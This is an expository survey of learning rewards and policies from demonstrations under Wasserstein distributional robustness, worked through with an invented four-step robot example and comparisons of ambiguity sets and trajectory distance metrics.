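# Learning rewards and policies from demonstrations under Wasserstein distributional robustness

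## Learning from demonstrations, and distances between distributions

Learning from demonstrations is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of an expert, also called a demonstrator, performing it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out that the expert need not be a person and that there may be several. People use this approach when a task is easier to show than to specify. For example, a taxi driver weighs time, fuel, stress and safety on every trip, but would find it hard to write down how much each one matters relative to the others.

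Demonstrations are expensive to collect, so there are usually few of them, and they contain mistakes and sensor errors. A learner that fits the records too closely also fits the mistakes. One remedy is to look for a reward or policy that does well on the recorded behaviour and on every distribution of behaviour close to it in Wasserstein distance. Only a few papers study this remedy for demonstrations specifically. Most of the theory comes from distributionally robust optimization, a method for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain, and from inverse optimization, which infers people's objectives from their choices.

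### The decision process, and a robot that walks four steps

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. At each time step the demonstrator is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function assigns a number r(s, a) to each state-action pair. A policy π gives each action a probability in every state, and these probabilities may also depend on the time step. Following a policy for a horizon of T steps produces a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T). The learner has N demonstrations, each a recorded trajectory of the demonstrator. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Many authors discount it by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1.

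A linear reward has the form r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ is a vector of known features and w is a vector of weights unknown to the learner. Summing the features along a trajectory τ gives its feature total, Φ(τ) = φ(s₁, a₁) + … + φ(s_T, a_T). The return is then w·Φ(τ), so it depends on the trajectory only through Φ(τ), which has one entry per feature however long the trajectory is.

In an invented example, a robot walks four steps, and two features count the steps that make progress and the steps on grass. There are four demonstrations. One candidate weight vector is w = (1, −2), so each step that makes progress adds 1 to the reward and each step on grass subtracts 2.

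| Demonstration | Steps that make progress | Steps on grass | Return under w = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The mean return also follows directly from the mean feature total, as 3.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.5.

The occupancy measure of a policy is its expected number of visits to each state-action pair. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a separate measure for each time step, while *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) discounts the visits and rescales them to sum to one. Under both definitions, multiplying each pair's visits by its reward and summing gives the expected return, up to the rescaling in the second. A table of numbers is an occupancy measure only if the visits to each state equal those contributed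 by the starting distribution and by transitions into that state.

### Copying the policy or inferring the reward

Imitation in the narrow sense copies the demonstrator's policy. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as supervised learning. Each recorded state is an input, the action taken there is the correct output, and the learner picks the policy with the smallest average loss over the demonstrations. A common loss is −log π(a | s), which is large when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability. The learner needs no simulator or model of the environment, but it has no guidance in states the demonstrator never visited, and its errors can compound there.

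Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward and then computes a policy that does well under it, which requires access to the environment or a model of it. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the choice between this and cloning depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. Inferring the reward is preferable when a few reward weights explain the demonstrator but the policy is hard to write down, while cloning is better if a simple policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and no reward in the learner's class produces it. For linear rewards, and with a term in the objective that favours random behaviour, they prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning gave a slower rate, 1/√N, for the excess loss.

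### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, and already named degeneracy as a key issue. Their condition for optimality makes the trouble visible. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write it for finitely many states, with one reward per state in a vector r, and with the actions relabelled so that a* is the observed action everywhere:

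(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

P_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and (I − γP_a*)⁻¹ r lists the discounted return from each state under the observed policy. The inequality requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A constant reward satisfies it because every state is then equally valuable and each row of P_a sums to one, so the left side is zero. Multiplying a reward that satisfies the inequality by a positive number gives another that does.

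Excluding constants does not solve the problem, because rewards can also differ by potential shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward of each move from s to s′, for any function h of the state. Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted additions cancel in pairs and leave only −h of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, positive scaling, and redistributing reward among possible next states without changing its expected value.

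An optimal demonstrator reveals even less than that ranking. Skalse and Abate show that, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always two rewards with the same optimal policies that rank the remaining policies differently. In the robot example, if (4, 0) is the best achievable feature total and the demonstrator always achieves it, then (1, −2), (1, −0.1) and (30, −1) explain the behaviour equally well, as does any other w with a positive first entry and a negative second one. A demonstrator that makes mistakes can reveal more. If it picks better actions more often than worse ones, according to an exactly known formula, its policy determines the ranking of all policies in that environment. This guarantee depends on the formula being right and does not carry over to a new environment.

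Some uses do not need the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their learner comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never recover the expert's reward. This is possible because, when the reward is linear in the features, a policy with the same expected feature total as the expert has the same expected return, whatever the weights w are.

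### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Matching the mean feature total still leaves a choice, since many distributions over trajectories share the same mean. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed taking the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most random one that matches. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution has the form

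P(τ) = exp(w·Φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·Φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories. Equal returns get equal probability, and one extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e ≈ 2.72. Under w = (1, −2), a robot trajectory with total (4, 0) is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as one with (4, 1). The learner chooses the w that makes the demonstrations most probable. Per demonstration the log-likelihood is w·Φ̄ − log Z(w), with Φ̄ the mean feature total of the data. This function is concave in w, and its gradient is Φ̄ minus the feature total that the model expects, so at the optimum the two agree.

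Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to 12 weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments, after discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most probable route shared on average 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival model. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning drivers' preferences, which the rival model also did, and about one percentage point came from the entropy principle.

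When actions have random outcomes, a trajectory depends on chance as well as preference, so the formula needs a correction. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) multiplies exp(w·Φ(τ)) by the transition probabilities along τ. Ziebart and colleagues had reached the same expression as an approximation, assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists this approximation among the method's main theoretical drawbacks and recommends a later variant, maximum causal entropy, to fix it. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the basic model and changes only the form of the reward.

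The entropy principle determines a unique distribution over trajectories, but it does not always determine a unique w. If a third feature counted the robot's steps, its total would be 4 on every trajectory, so its contribution would cancel against Z(w) and its weight could take any value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour characterise in general the directions in which w can change without changing the distribution, and show that they are the same at every w.

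Even where w is unique, it can depend heavily on a single recorded step. Suppose that at each of its four steps the robot freely chooses whether to make progress and whether to tread on grass. The model then treats the choices as independent, with probability e^w₁/(1 + e^w₁) for progress and e^w₂/(1 + e^w₂) for grass. Matching the mean total (3.5, 0.5) requires probabilities of 7/8 and 1/8, so w = (ln 7, −ln 7), about (1.95, −1.95). If a sensor had missed one of the two grass steps in the data, the grass weight would be −ln 15, about −2.71. If it had missed both, no finite weight would fit best, because lowering the weight would always make the data more probable.

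### The Wasserstein distance

The empirical distribution puts weight 1/N on each of the N demonstrations, or 1/4 on each row of the robot's table. Minimising the average loss over the data means minimising the expected loss under this distribution. The minimised loss is too low on average, and Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For a w fixed in advance, the average loss on a random sample is correct in expectation. But the learner picks w after seeing the sample, and the expected value of a minimum is never above the minimum of the expected values. The minimised loss therefore tends to understate what even the best w would lose on fresh data, and the chosen w can do no better than the best w. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

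To measure how far the empirical distribution may be from the true one, the learner first needs a ground metric, which is a distance d(τ, τ′) between two trajectories. For the robot, let d be the difference in progress steps plus the difference in grass steps. Two walks with the same totals are therefore at distance zero, even if they touch the grass at different moments. A function f of the trajectory has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number with |f(τ) − f(τ′)| ≤ L·d(τ, τ′) for all pairs of trajectories. The return under w = (1, −2) has L = 2, because adding or removing one grass step changes the return by 2, while one progress step changes it by only 1.

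The 1-Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) between two distributions is the smallest average ground distance that probability must move to turn P into Q. Kuhn and colleagues compare this to reshaping one pile of dirt into another, where the effort is the amount of dirt times the distance it travels. A transport plan lists how much probability moves from each point to each other point, and it can split the probability at one point among several destinations. For example, if P has all its weight on (4, 0), and Q has half on (4, 1) and half on (3, 0), the plan moves half the weight to each of Q's points over a distance of 1, so W = 1. If P and Q each put all their weight on a single trajectory, W is the ground distance between the two trajectories. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative that compares probabilities point by point, is infinite whenever those trajectories differ, however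 slightly, as Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues note.

Erasing the grass step from the fourth demonstration changes (3, 1) to (3, 0). This moves a quarter of the probability a distance of 1, so W(P, Q) is at most 0.25. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, W(P, Q) equals the largest gap between the means of f under P and under Q, over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The number of grass steps is such a function, and its mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so W(P, Q) is also at least 0.25 and no other plan can improve on this one.

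By the same theorem, if a function f has Lipschitz constant L, its mean differs between P and Q by at most L·W(P, Q). For the robot's return, this bound is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the mean return rises by exactly that much, from 2.5 to 3.

### Minimising the worst case

Robust learning puts these pieces together. Let P̂ be the empirical distribution and ℓ(w, τ) the loss of the weights w on trajectory τ, for instance the negative log-likelihood log Z(w) − w·Φ(τ). In place of the average loss, the learner solves

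minimise over w: the maximum of E_Q[ℓ(w, τ)] over all Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ε.

The distributions Q within distance ε of the data form a Wasserstein ball of radius ε. The ball is one kind of ambiguity set, which is a set of distributions over which one takes the worst case. Kuhn and colleagues interpret the problem as a game in which the decision-maker chooses w and an adversary, after seeing w, chooses the Q in the set with the highest expected loss. To imitate rather than infer a reward, the learner replaces w with a policy. At ε = 0 the adversary can only choose the data distribution, so the problem reduces to the ordinary fit. For larger ε, the worst-case loss is at least as large as the true expected loss whenever the ball contains the true distribution, because the maximum is taken over every distribution in the ball.

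The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a strong dual often reduces it to a finite problem. Kuhn and colleagues present this theory for a random numerical vector. A trajectory can replace the vector, but its actions may be discrete, and each state must be reachable from the previous one under the environment's dynamics. A ball that ignores these constraints also contains distributions that assign probability to impossible trajectories.

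## What the Wasserstein ball contains and what the adversary may change

Whether the ball should contain impossible trajectories depends on what counts as a data point and on what the learner is unsure about. The general problem leaves both open. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, study it for data points of almost any kind:

minimise over θ: the supremum of E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)] over all distributions Q on Ξ with W(Q, P̂) ≤ ε.

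In learning from demonstrations, θ stands for the reward weights w or the policy π, ξ is one data point, and Ξ is the support. The supremum is the smallest number that the expected loss never exceeds. It replaces the maximum because a worst distribution may not exist. If Ξ is unbounded, the adversary may be able to keep raising the loss slightly by moving less and less probability further and further away.

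Gao and Kleywegt prove that when a worst distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 points. The adversary moves each demonstration to a single new place, except that it may split one demonstration between two places. Each destination maximises the loss minus λ times the distance moved, where λ is the same for every demonstration.

In the robot example, take w = (1, −2), ε = 0.25 and the negative return as the loss. Grass steps change the return most per unit of distance, so the adversary uses all of ε to add grass steps, and the mean return falls from 2.5 to 2. It can do this by changing demonstration 2 from (4, 0) to (4, 1), or by moving a third of demonstration 1's weight from (4, 1) to (4, 4), three units away. With this loss, a small error that is common can therefore lower the mean return as much as a large error that is rare.

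At large radii, the support limits how far the adversary can lower the return. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out that once ε reaches the largest distance between two points of the support, the learner guards against the single worst point. If the robot's totals can each be anything from 0 to 4, this happens at ε = 8. The worst walk then makes no progress, treads on grass at every step and has a return of −8.

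### What counts as one data point

| Data point | Centre of the ball | Changes open to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | N points of weight 1/N | Rewriting a demonstration, including several steps together |
| State-action pair | NT points of weight 1/(NT) | Altering single steps, regardless of what comes before and after |
| Situation and response | N pairs of weight 1/N | Altering the response, the situation, or both |
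| Whole dataset | One point of weight 1 | Altering all the demonstrations in concert |

Splitting trajectories into state-action pairs discards their order, but for some losses this doesn't change the worst case. This holds if the loss is a sum over the T steps, as in behavioural cloning, the distance between two trajectories is the sum of the distances between their corresponding steps, and any step may follow any other. A ball of radius ε over trajectories then gives the same worst case as a ball of radius ε/T over pairs, with the loss per pair multiplied by T. This follows from Gao and Kleywegt's general duality theorem, which does not come from work on demonstrations. The equality can fail when the dynamics limit which steps may follow one another.

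*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses a separate ball for each time step. The ball is centred on the state the expert reached at that step and contains every distribution of states whose root-mean-square distance from that centre is at most a fixed radius. The adversary can push a drone off course, but it cannot give the learner a wrong command to imitate, because the target is always the expert's action at the new state. No constraint links the balls, so the states the adversary chooses at one step need not lead to those it chooses at the next.

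The data in inverse optimization are often pairs of a situation and a response. For the robot, the situation could be a map of the garden and the response a walk through it. An adversary that may change both can keep the walk and move the lawn, so that a detour around the grass becomes a walk across it. Assigning infinite distance to any change in the situation prevents this. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (2020) puts the ball around the observed noisy decisions alone, while *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) puts it around a whole noisy dataset.

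Very few papers put a Wasserstein ball around demonstrations. The three just named are closely related work, but none centres the ball on an empirical distribution of whole trajectories. The theory for that case has to come from general results. Gao and Kleywegt's theorem does not require the support to be convex or its points to be numerical vectors, so it also covers discrete actions and trajectories that must obey a transition model.

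### Impossible trajectories and impossible frequencies

Suppose the lawn borders only the first step of the robot's walk. At that step the robot slips onto the grass with probability 0.1, whatever action it takes, and it cannot touch grass later. The four demonstrations are the same as before, so two of them contain a slip.

If the support Ξ includes every sequence of states and actions, the adversary may still use (4, 4), which this robot can never produce. Restricting Ξ to feasible trajectories removes it. At ε = 0.25 the restriction doesn't change the worst-case return, because the adversary can use its whole budget to add a slip to a demonstration that had none. At ε = 0.75 the restriction raises the worst-case mean return from 1 to 1.25, because the adversary has no more slips to add after using 0.5 of its budget and uses the rest to remove progress.

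Sensor noise can make a recorded trajectory infeasible, like a GPS trace that runs through a building. If the demonstrations are more than ε from the feasible trajectories on average, the ball contains no distribution over feasible trajectories.

A distribution can contain only feasible trajectories and still be one that no policy produces. For example, no policy produces a distribution in which every walk begins with a slip, because every policy slips one time in ten. To exclude such distributions, the learner must require that under Q the next state follows the known transition probabilities, given any history and action. If policies may depend on the history, these conditions are linear in Q, so the set of permitted distributions stays convex. However, they restrict Q as a whole rather than its individual points, so the simple worst case with N + 1 points is no longer guaranteed.

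The conditions also exclude the data, because half of the demonstrations contain a slip and no policy has a slip rate of 50%. The mean number of grass steps must fall from 0.5 to 0.1, so any distribution that a policy can produce is at least 0.4 away from the data. At ε = 0.25, the ball would therefore contain no distribution that the adversary could choose.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, want an ambiguity set that is large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological ones that make decisions too cautious. For demonstrations, the right restriction depends on where the doubt comes from:

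- If the recordings are accurate and merely few, some policy produces the true distribution. Requiring this of Q removes only false candidates, provided that the transition probabilities are right and ε is large enough.
- If the learner has to do well on future recordings with the same sensor errors, the true distribution of recordings may include infeasible trajectories, and the support should too.
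- If the environment may change, Q should be consistent with some transition model near the old one, but not necessarily with the old one.

### One mistaken demonstration and one missing behaviour

Two tests help distinguish the Wasserstein ball from similar methods. Both use the earlier example of the robot that may walk on grass at any step. In the first test, the grass step in demonstration 1 is a sensor error, and the true total is (4, 0). In the second, the demonstrator sometimes walks straight across the lawn, with total (4, 4), but does not do so in any of the four recordings.

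At ε = 0.25 the Wasserstein ball contains both the corrected data and distributions that give the lawn crossing a probability of up to 1/12, moved there from demonstration 1. The learner therefore guards against both, but it does not necessarily repair the mistake. Correcting the data would lower the grass weight in the maximum entropy fit from −1.95 to −2.71. Solving the robust problem for the same loss and ε = 0.25 gives w = (1.69, −1.69), so the grass weight moves further from its corrected value. This happens because the adversary maximizes the loss. The worst distribution at the solution has a mean total of (3.375, 0.625), with less progress and more grass than in the recordings. The learner does gain a bound on the loss of these weights on the corrected data.

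Removing outliers calls for optimising for the best distribution in the ambiguity set instead of the worst. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that this optimistic approach recovers many estimators from robust statistics, the field that studies how to cope with outliers. For the robot, the optimistic version has two equally good solutions. One correctly removes a grass step, and the other adds a progress step that never happened.

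### Moment sets and divergence balls

A moment set contains every distribution on the support whose averages of chosen quantities take prescribed values. If it fixes the robot's mean feature total at (3.5, 0.5), it excludes the corrected data, whose mean is (3.5, 0.25). It allows the lawn crossing with a probability of up to 1/8 if the robot otherwise avoids grass. But for a linear reward, the return and the maximum entropy loss depend on Q only through the mean feature total. With that mean fixed, the adversary cannot change either one, so the robust fit equals the ordinary one.

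Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann also describe moment sets that let the means vary within a region. If the ground metric is the difference in feature totals and the support does not restrict the mean further, the Wasserstein ball allows exactly the means within ε of the recorded one. With a linear reward, a moment set with those means then gives the same worst case as the ball.

The two sets differ for losses that depend on more than the mean, such as the probability of crossing the lawn. *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (2019) compares them on two centres with different spreads. The moment set gave identical results for both, while the Wasserstein set gave the more spread-out centre a fatter tail.

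A divergence ball contains the distributions whose probabilities are close, point by point, to those of the centre. If the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence from the data to Q is finite, Q can only reweight the recorded trajectories, so the lawn crossing has probability zero at any radius. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) raises the same objection for rare discrete events. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that when the true distribution is continuous, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the samples contains it with probability zero.

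With a divergence ball, the adversary can discard the mistaken demonstration if the Kullback–Leibler radius is at least ln(4/3), about 0.29. It has no reason to do so unless that demonstration has a low loss. Under w = (1, −2), the adversary shifts weight towards demonstration 4, which has the lowest return. The mean return cannot fall below that demonstration's return of 1, however large the radius.

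Some divergences behave differently. Burg entropy, which Gao and Kleywegt mention, lets the adversary move some probability anywhere. The most it can move depends only on the radius, not on how extreme the destination is. At a radius of 0.1, the maximum is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, whether the new trajectory contains one extra grass step or ends in a crash.

They also give an example in which ignoring distance ranks distributions in the wrong order. A camera loses some contrast, so the recorded histogram of grey levels is a squeezed version of the true one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded and true histograms is 5.05, but it is only 2.33 between the recorded histogram and that of a picture too dark to show much detail. Any Kullback–Leibler ball around the recorded histogram that includes the true one therefore also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance from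 the recorded histogram is 30.7 for the true histogram and 84.0 for the dark one, so a Wasserstein ball can include the true histogram and exclude the dark one.

### Doubt about the environment

A ball around the transition model guards instead against changes in the dynamics, such as a floor that has become more slippery since the demonstrator walked on it. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a Wasserstein ball of this kind, centred on the dynamics of a simulator rather than on a set of demonstrations.

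Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, apply the idea to imitation from recordings alone. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 Learning for Dynamics and Control conference. The problem is to

minimise over π: the maximum over T of E[L(π(·|s), π_D(·|s))], where s follows the states that π_D visits under T.

π_D is the demonstrator's policy, and L measures the gap between the learner's and the demonstrator's choice of action. The adversary chooses the transition model T. For each state-action pair, its next-state distribution must lie within total variation distance ρ of the original, where total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The demonstrator's policy stays fixed, and only the states it leads to can change.

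Recordings from one environment do not show what would happen in another. Agrawal and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose an occupancy measure instead of a transition model. They prove that when the transitions change by ρ, the discounted occupancy measure changes by at most ρ/(1 − γ) in total variation. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 in the transitions could change the occupancy by up to 0.1.

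Many measures within that distance could not arise in any environment, so the method also imposes the balance equation, the condition on visits to each state that every occupancy measure must meet. The method counts triples of state, action and next state, so it can write this condition without knowing T. The adversary's best response is then a weight on each recorded transition, and the algorithm alternates between updating these weights and the policy.

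Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking robots, changing quantities such as gravity, joint stiffness and motor range. They compared it with behavioural cloning and with an earlier robust version of cloning that does not impose the balance equation. The new method was the most robust on three of the robots, but on the fourth, HalfCheetah, its performance declined more steeply under strong damping and friction. The earlier method had a slight advantage because its settings were tuned for each robot, while the new method used settings tuned on a single robot for all four.

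*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) gives more direct evidence on the value of the balance equation. Its method starts from a model pretrained on many behaviours and uses demonstrations to choose a short vector that selects one of them. The light version allows any distribution of visited states within a total variation ball, and the heavy version also requires the distribution to satisfy the balance equation. The heavy version is less conservative and more robust, but requires solving a larger optimization problem.

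Neither test suits these methods. A mistaken action becomes part of the demonstrator's policy, and changing the floor does not correct it. A more slippery floor might carry the demonstrator onto the lawn more often, but the weights apply only to recorded transitions, so they cannot add behaviour that was never recorded.

Two other methods have similar names or aims. DrilDICE, from *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024), keeps the dynamics fixed and guards against recordings that show some states too often or too rarely, for instance because collection was biased or trajectories are incomplete. It does not address noisy expert actions. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025), which shares its main title with a different paper from 2021, leaves policy training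 unchanged and adds a controller that counteracts disturbances and model errors. Its Wasserstein sets bound the effect of these disturbances and errors on the distribution of the system's state.

### The distance as the loss

Other methods use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the learner's behaviour is from the expert's. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xiao, Herman and colleagues (2019) choose the policy π that minimises W(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π), where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the expert and H(π) is an entropy term that favours random behaviour. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, this problem also has an adversary, which chooses a reward with Lipschitz constant at most 1 to widen the gap in expected reward between expert and learner, but cannot change the expert's distribution.

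*A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (2023) uses the name "Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning" for another kind of matching, between distributions of trajectories. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) matches the distribution of returns, so that the learner copies the expert's attitude to risk as well as the average performance. Under w = (1, −2), a learner would match the robot's data perfectly if its returns were 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probability 1/4 each.

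A learner that matches the recordings perfectly repeats the false grass step as often as they show it. Now suppose a learner reproduces the recorded totals, except that one walk in twelve makes the missing lawn crossing instead of having total (4, 1). Its distribution of totals is then 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 from the data. Matching counts this difference as an imitation error and trains the learner to avoid it, whereas a ball of radius 0.25 includes it as possible demonstrator behaviour.

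## Choosing a distance between trajectories

The radius of a Wasserstein ball has no meaning until the learner chooses a ground metric. The robot's metric so far does not depend on the order of the steps, but other metrics depend on timing. Zhu and colleagues regard the choice of ground metric as the main modelling decision in reinforcement learning methods that use optimal transport.

Let δ_t be the distance between the t-th steps of two trajectories, for instance the number of metres between two positions. Several methods combine δ₁, …, δ_T into one number. We can compare them on a trajectory through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the same trajectory started one step late, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The two trajectories agree at the first step and are one unit apart at the other four.

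| Ground metric | Formula | Five steps | T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | δ₁ + … + δ_T | 4 | T − 1 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | δ₁ + γδ₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹δ_T | 3.1 | approaches 9 |
| Euclidean | √(δ₁² + … + δ_T²) | 2 | √(T − 1) |
| Maximum | the largest δ_t | 1 | 1 |
| Feature total, with position as the feature | ‖Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′)‖ | 4 | T − 1 |
| Dynamic time warping | smallest distance after repeating steps to align the walks | 1 | 1 |

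Dynamic time warping repeats the 0 in the punctual walk and the 3 in the late one. This gives 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, which differ only in the last position.

At T = 101, the same one-step delay gives a sum distance of 100, a Euclidean distance of 10 and a maximum distance of 1. The distance between feature totals depends on the features. If the feature counts steps that make progress, the late walk has one fewer such step at any horizon, so the distance is 1.

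### How much the return can change

Suppose the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between two steps. The returns of two trajectories then differ by at most L(δ₁ + … + δ_T), where δ_t is the distance between the trajectories at step t. Under the sum metric, the return therefore has Lipschitz constant L, however long the trajectory is. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the δ_t is at most √T times the Euclidean distance, so the constant under the Euclidean metric is L√T. The sum is also at most T times the largest δ_t, so the constant under the maximum metric is LT. The difference in returns reaches all three bounds when every step shifts by the same amount in the direction in which the reward changes fastest. These constants follow from the definitions, not from research on demonstrations.

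In the example, let the reward equal the position, so L = 1. Starting late lowers the return from 10 to 6. The bound on this change is 1 × 4 = 4 under the sum metric, √5 × 2 ≈ 4.5 under the Euclidean metric and 5 × 1 = 5 under the maximum metric.

Discounting the return keeps the constants bounded as T grows. They are at most L/√(1 − γ²) for the Euclidean metric and L/(1 − γ) for the maximum, or about 2.3L and 10L at γ = 0.9. The discounted return has constant L under the discounted-sum metric. That metric suits an undiscounted return badly, because a change at the last step adds almost nothing to the distance but still has its full effect on the return. The constant for the undiscounted return is L/γᵀ⁻¹, or about 38,000L at γ = 0.9 and T = 101.

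For a linear reward, robustness adds a penalty to the loss equal to the radius times the constant. A metric with a larger constant is not necessarily worse, because it may need a smaller radius. Suppose a sensor shifts every position by 0.1 over 100 steps. To contain the correct trajectories, the ball needs a radius of 10 under the sum metric, 1 under the Euclidean metric and 0.1 under the maximum metric. The constants are L, 10L and 100L, so the penalty is 10L under all three.

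Suppose the sensor makes only one error of 0.1 in each trajectory. The ball needs a radius of 0.1 under all three metrics, and the products are 0.1L, L and 10L. With the maximum metric, the learner guards against a change in return a hundred times as large as the error can cause.

The maximum metric is better at limiting large isolated errors when small errors affect every step. Under the sum metric with a radius of 10, the adversary can move one position in every demonstration by 10 units. Under the maximum metric with a radius of 0.1, it can do this only to demonstrations that make up 1% of the probability.

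When the support contains only feasible trajectories, the sum metric puts early pauses farther from the original walk than late ones. A pause at the start delays every later position and gives a distance of 4, while a pause before the last step produces 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, at a distance of 1. If the reward counts progress steps, either pause lowers the return by 1, so the adversary puts its errors at the end of the trajectories, even if the demonstrator is no more likely to pause there. Comparing the numbers of progress steps removes this bias, because both pauses are then at a distance of 1.

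For a linear reward w·Φ(τ), if the distance between trajectories is the distance between their feature totals, the Lipschitz constant depends only on w. It is the largest absolute weight if the distance sums the absolute differences in the totals, and the Euclidean length of w if the distance is Euclidean. For w = (1, −2) these are 2 and √5 ≈ 2.24. Different trajectories with the same totals are at distance zero, which is harmless here because their returns are equal. In behavioural cloning, however, such trajectories can have different losses, and the loss then has no finite Lipschitz constant under this distance.

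### Time warping

Recordings often contain pauses and late starts. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that waits a long time before picking up a tool. Dynamic time warping is appealing because it ignores such differences in timing.

*Semi-Metrification of the Dynamic Time Warping Distance* (Jain, 2018) defines the dynamic time warping distance through warping paths. A warping path pairs the elements of one sequence with those of another. It starts by pairing the first elements of both sequences and ends by pairing the last, and each step advances by one element in one or both sequences. The distance is the square root of the smallest sum of squared differences between paired elements along any such path.

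This distance can be zero between trajectories with different returns. For example, repeating elements turns both 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1, 1, so the distance between them is zero. If the reward equals the position, their returns are 2 and 1. A ball of radius zero should contain only the recorded distribution, but under this distance it also contains distributions in which the adversary has halved a demonstration's return. The gap between returns grows with the horizon T. A walk that reaches position 1 at its second step and stays there has a return of T − 1, while one that arrives only at the last step has a return of 1, yet the distance between them is still zero. The return therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance.

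Time warping is also not a metric, as Jain shows with the sequences (0, 1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 2). The distance from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 1) is 0, and the distance from (0, 1) to (0, 2) is 1. The distance from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 2) is √2, which is more than the sum of the other two, so the triangle inequality fails. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) proves that no single constant factor makes the inequality hold for all sequence lengths. In its experiments, 15% of triples of random walks violated the inequality under the Euclidean form and 20% under a form that adds up absolute differences, while no triples of white noise did.

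Two repairs address the mathematical defects. Taking the largest difference along the path gives a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Jain instead deletes consecutive repeats before comparing sequences, which makes the distance independent of how long a sequence stays at one value, and zero only for sequences that are identical after the deletion. Neither repair helps with returns, because the sequences 0, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1 remain at distance zero.

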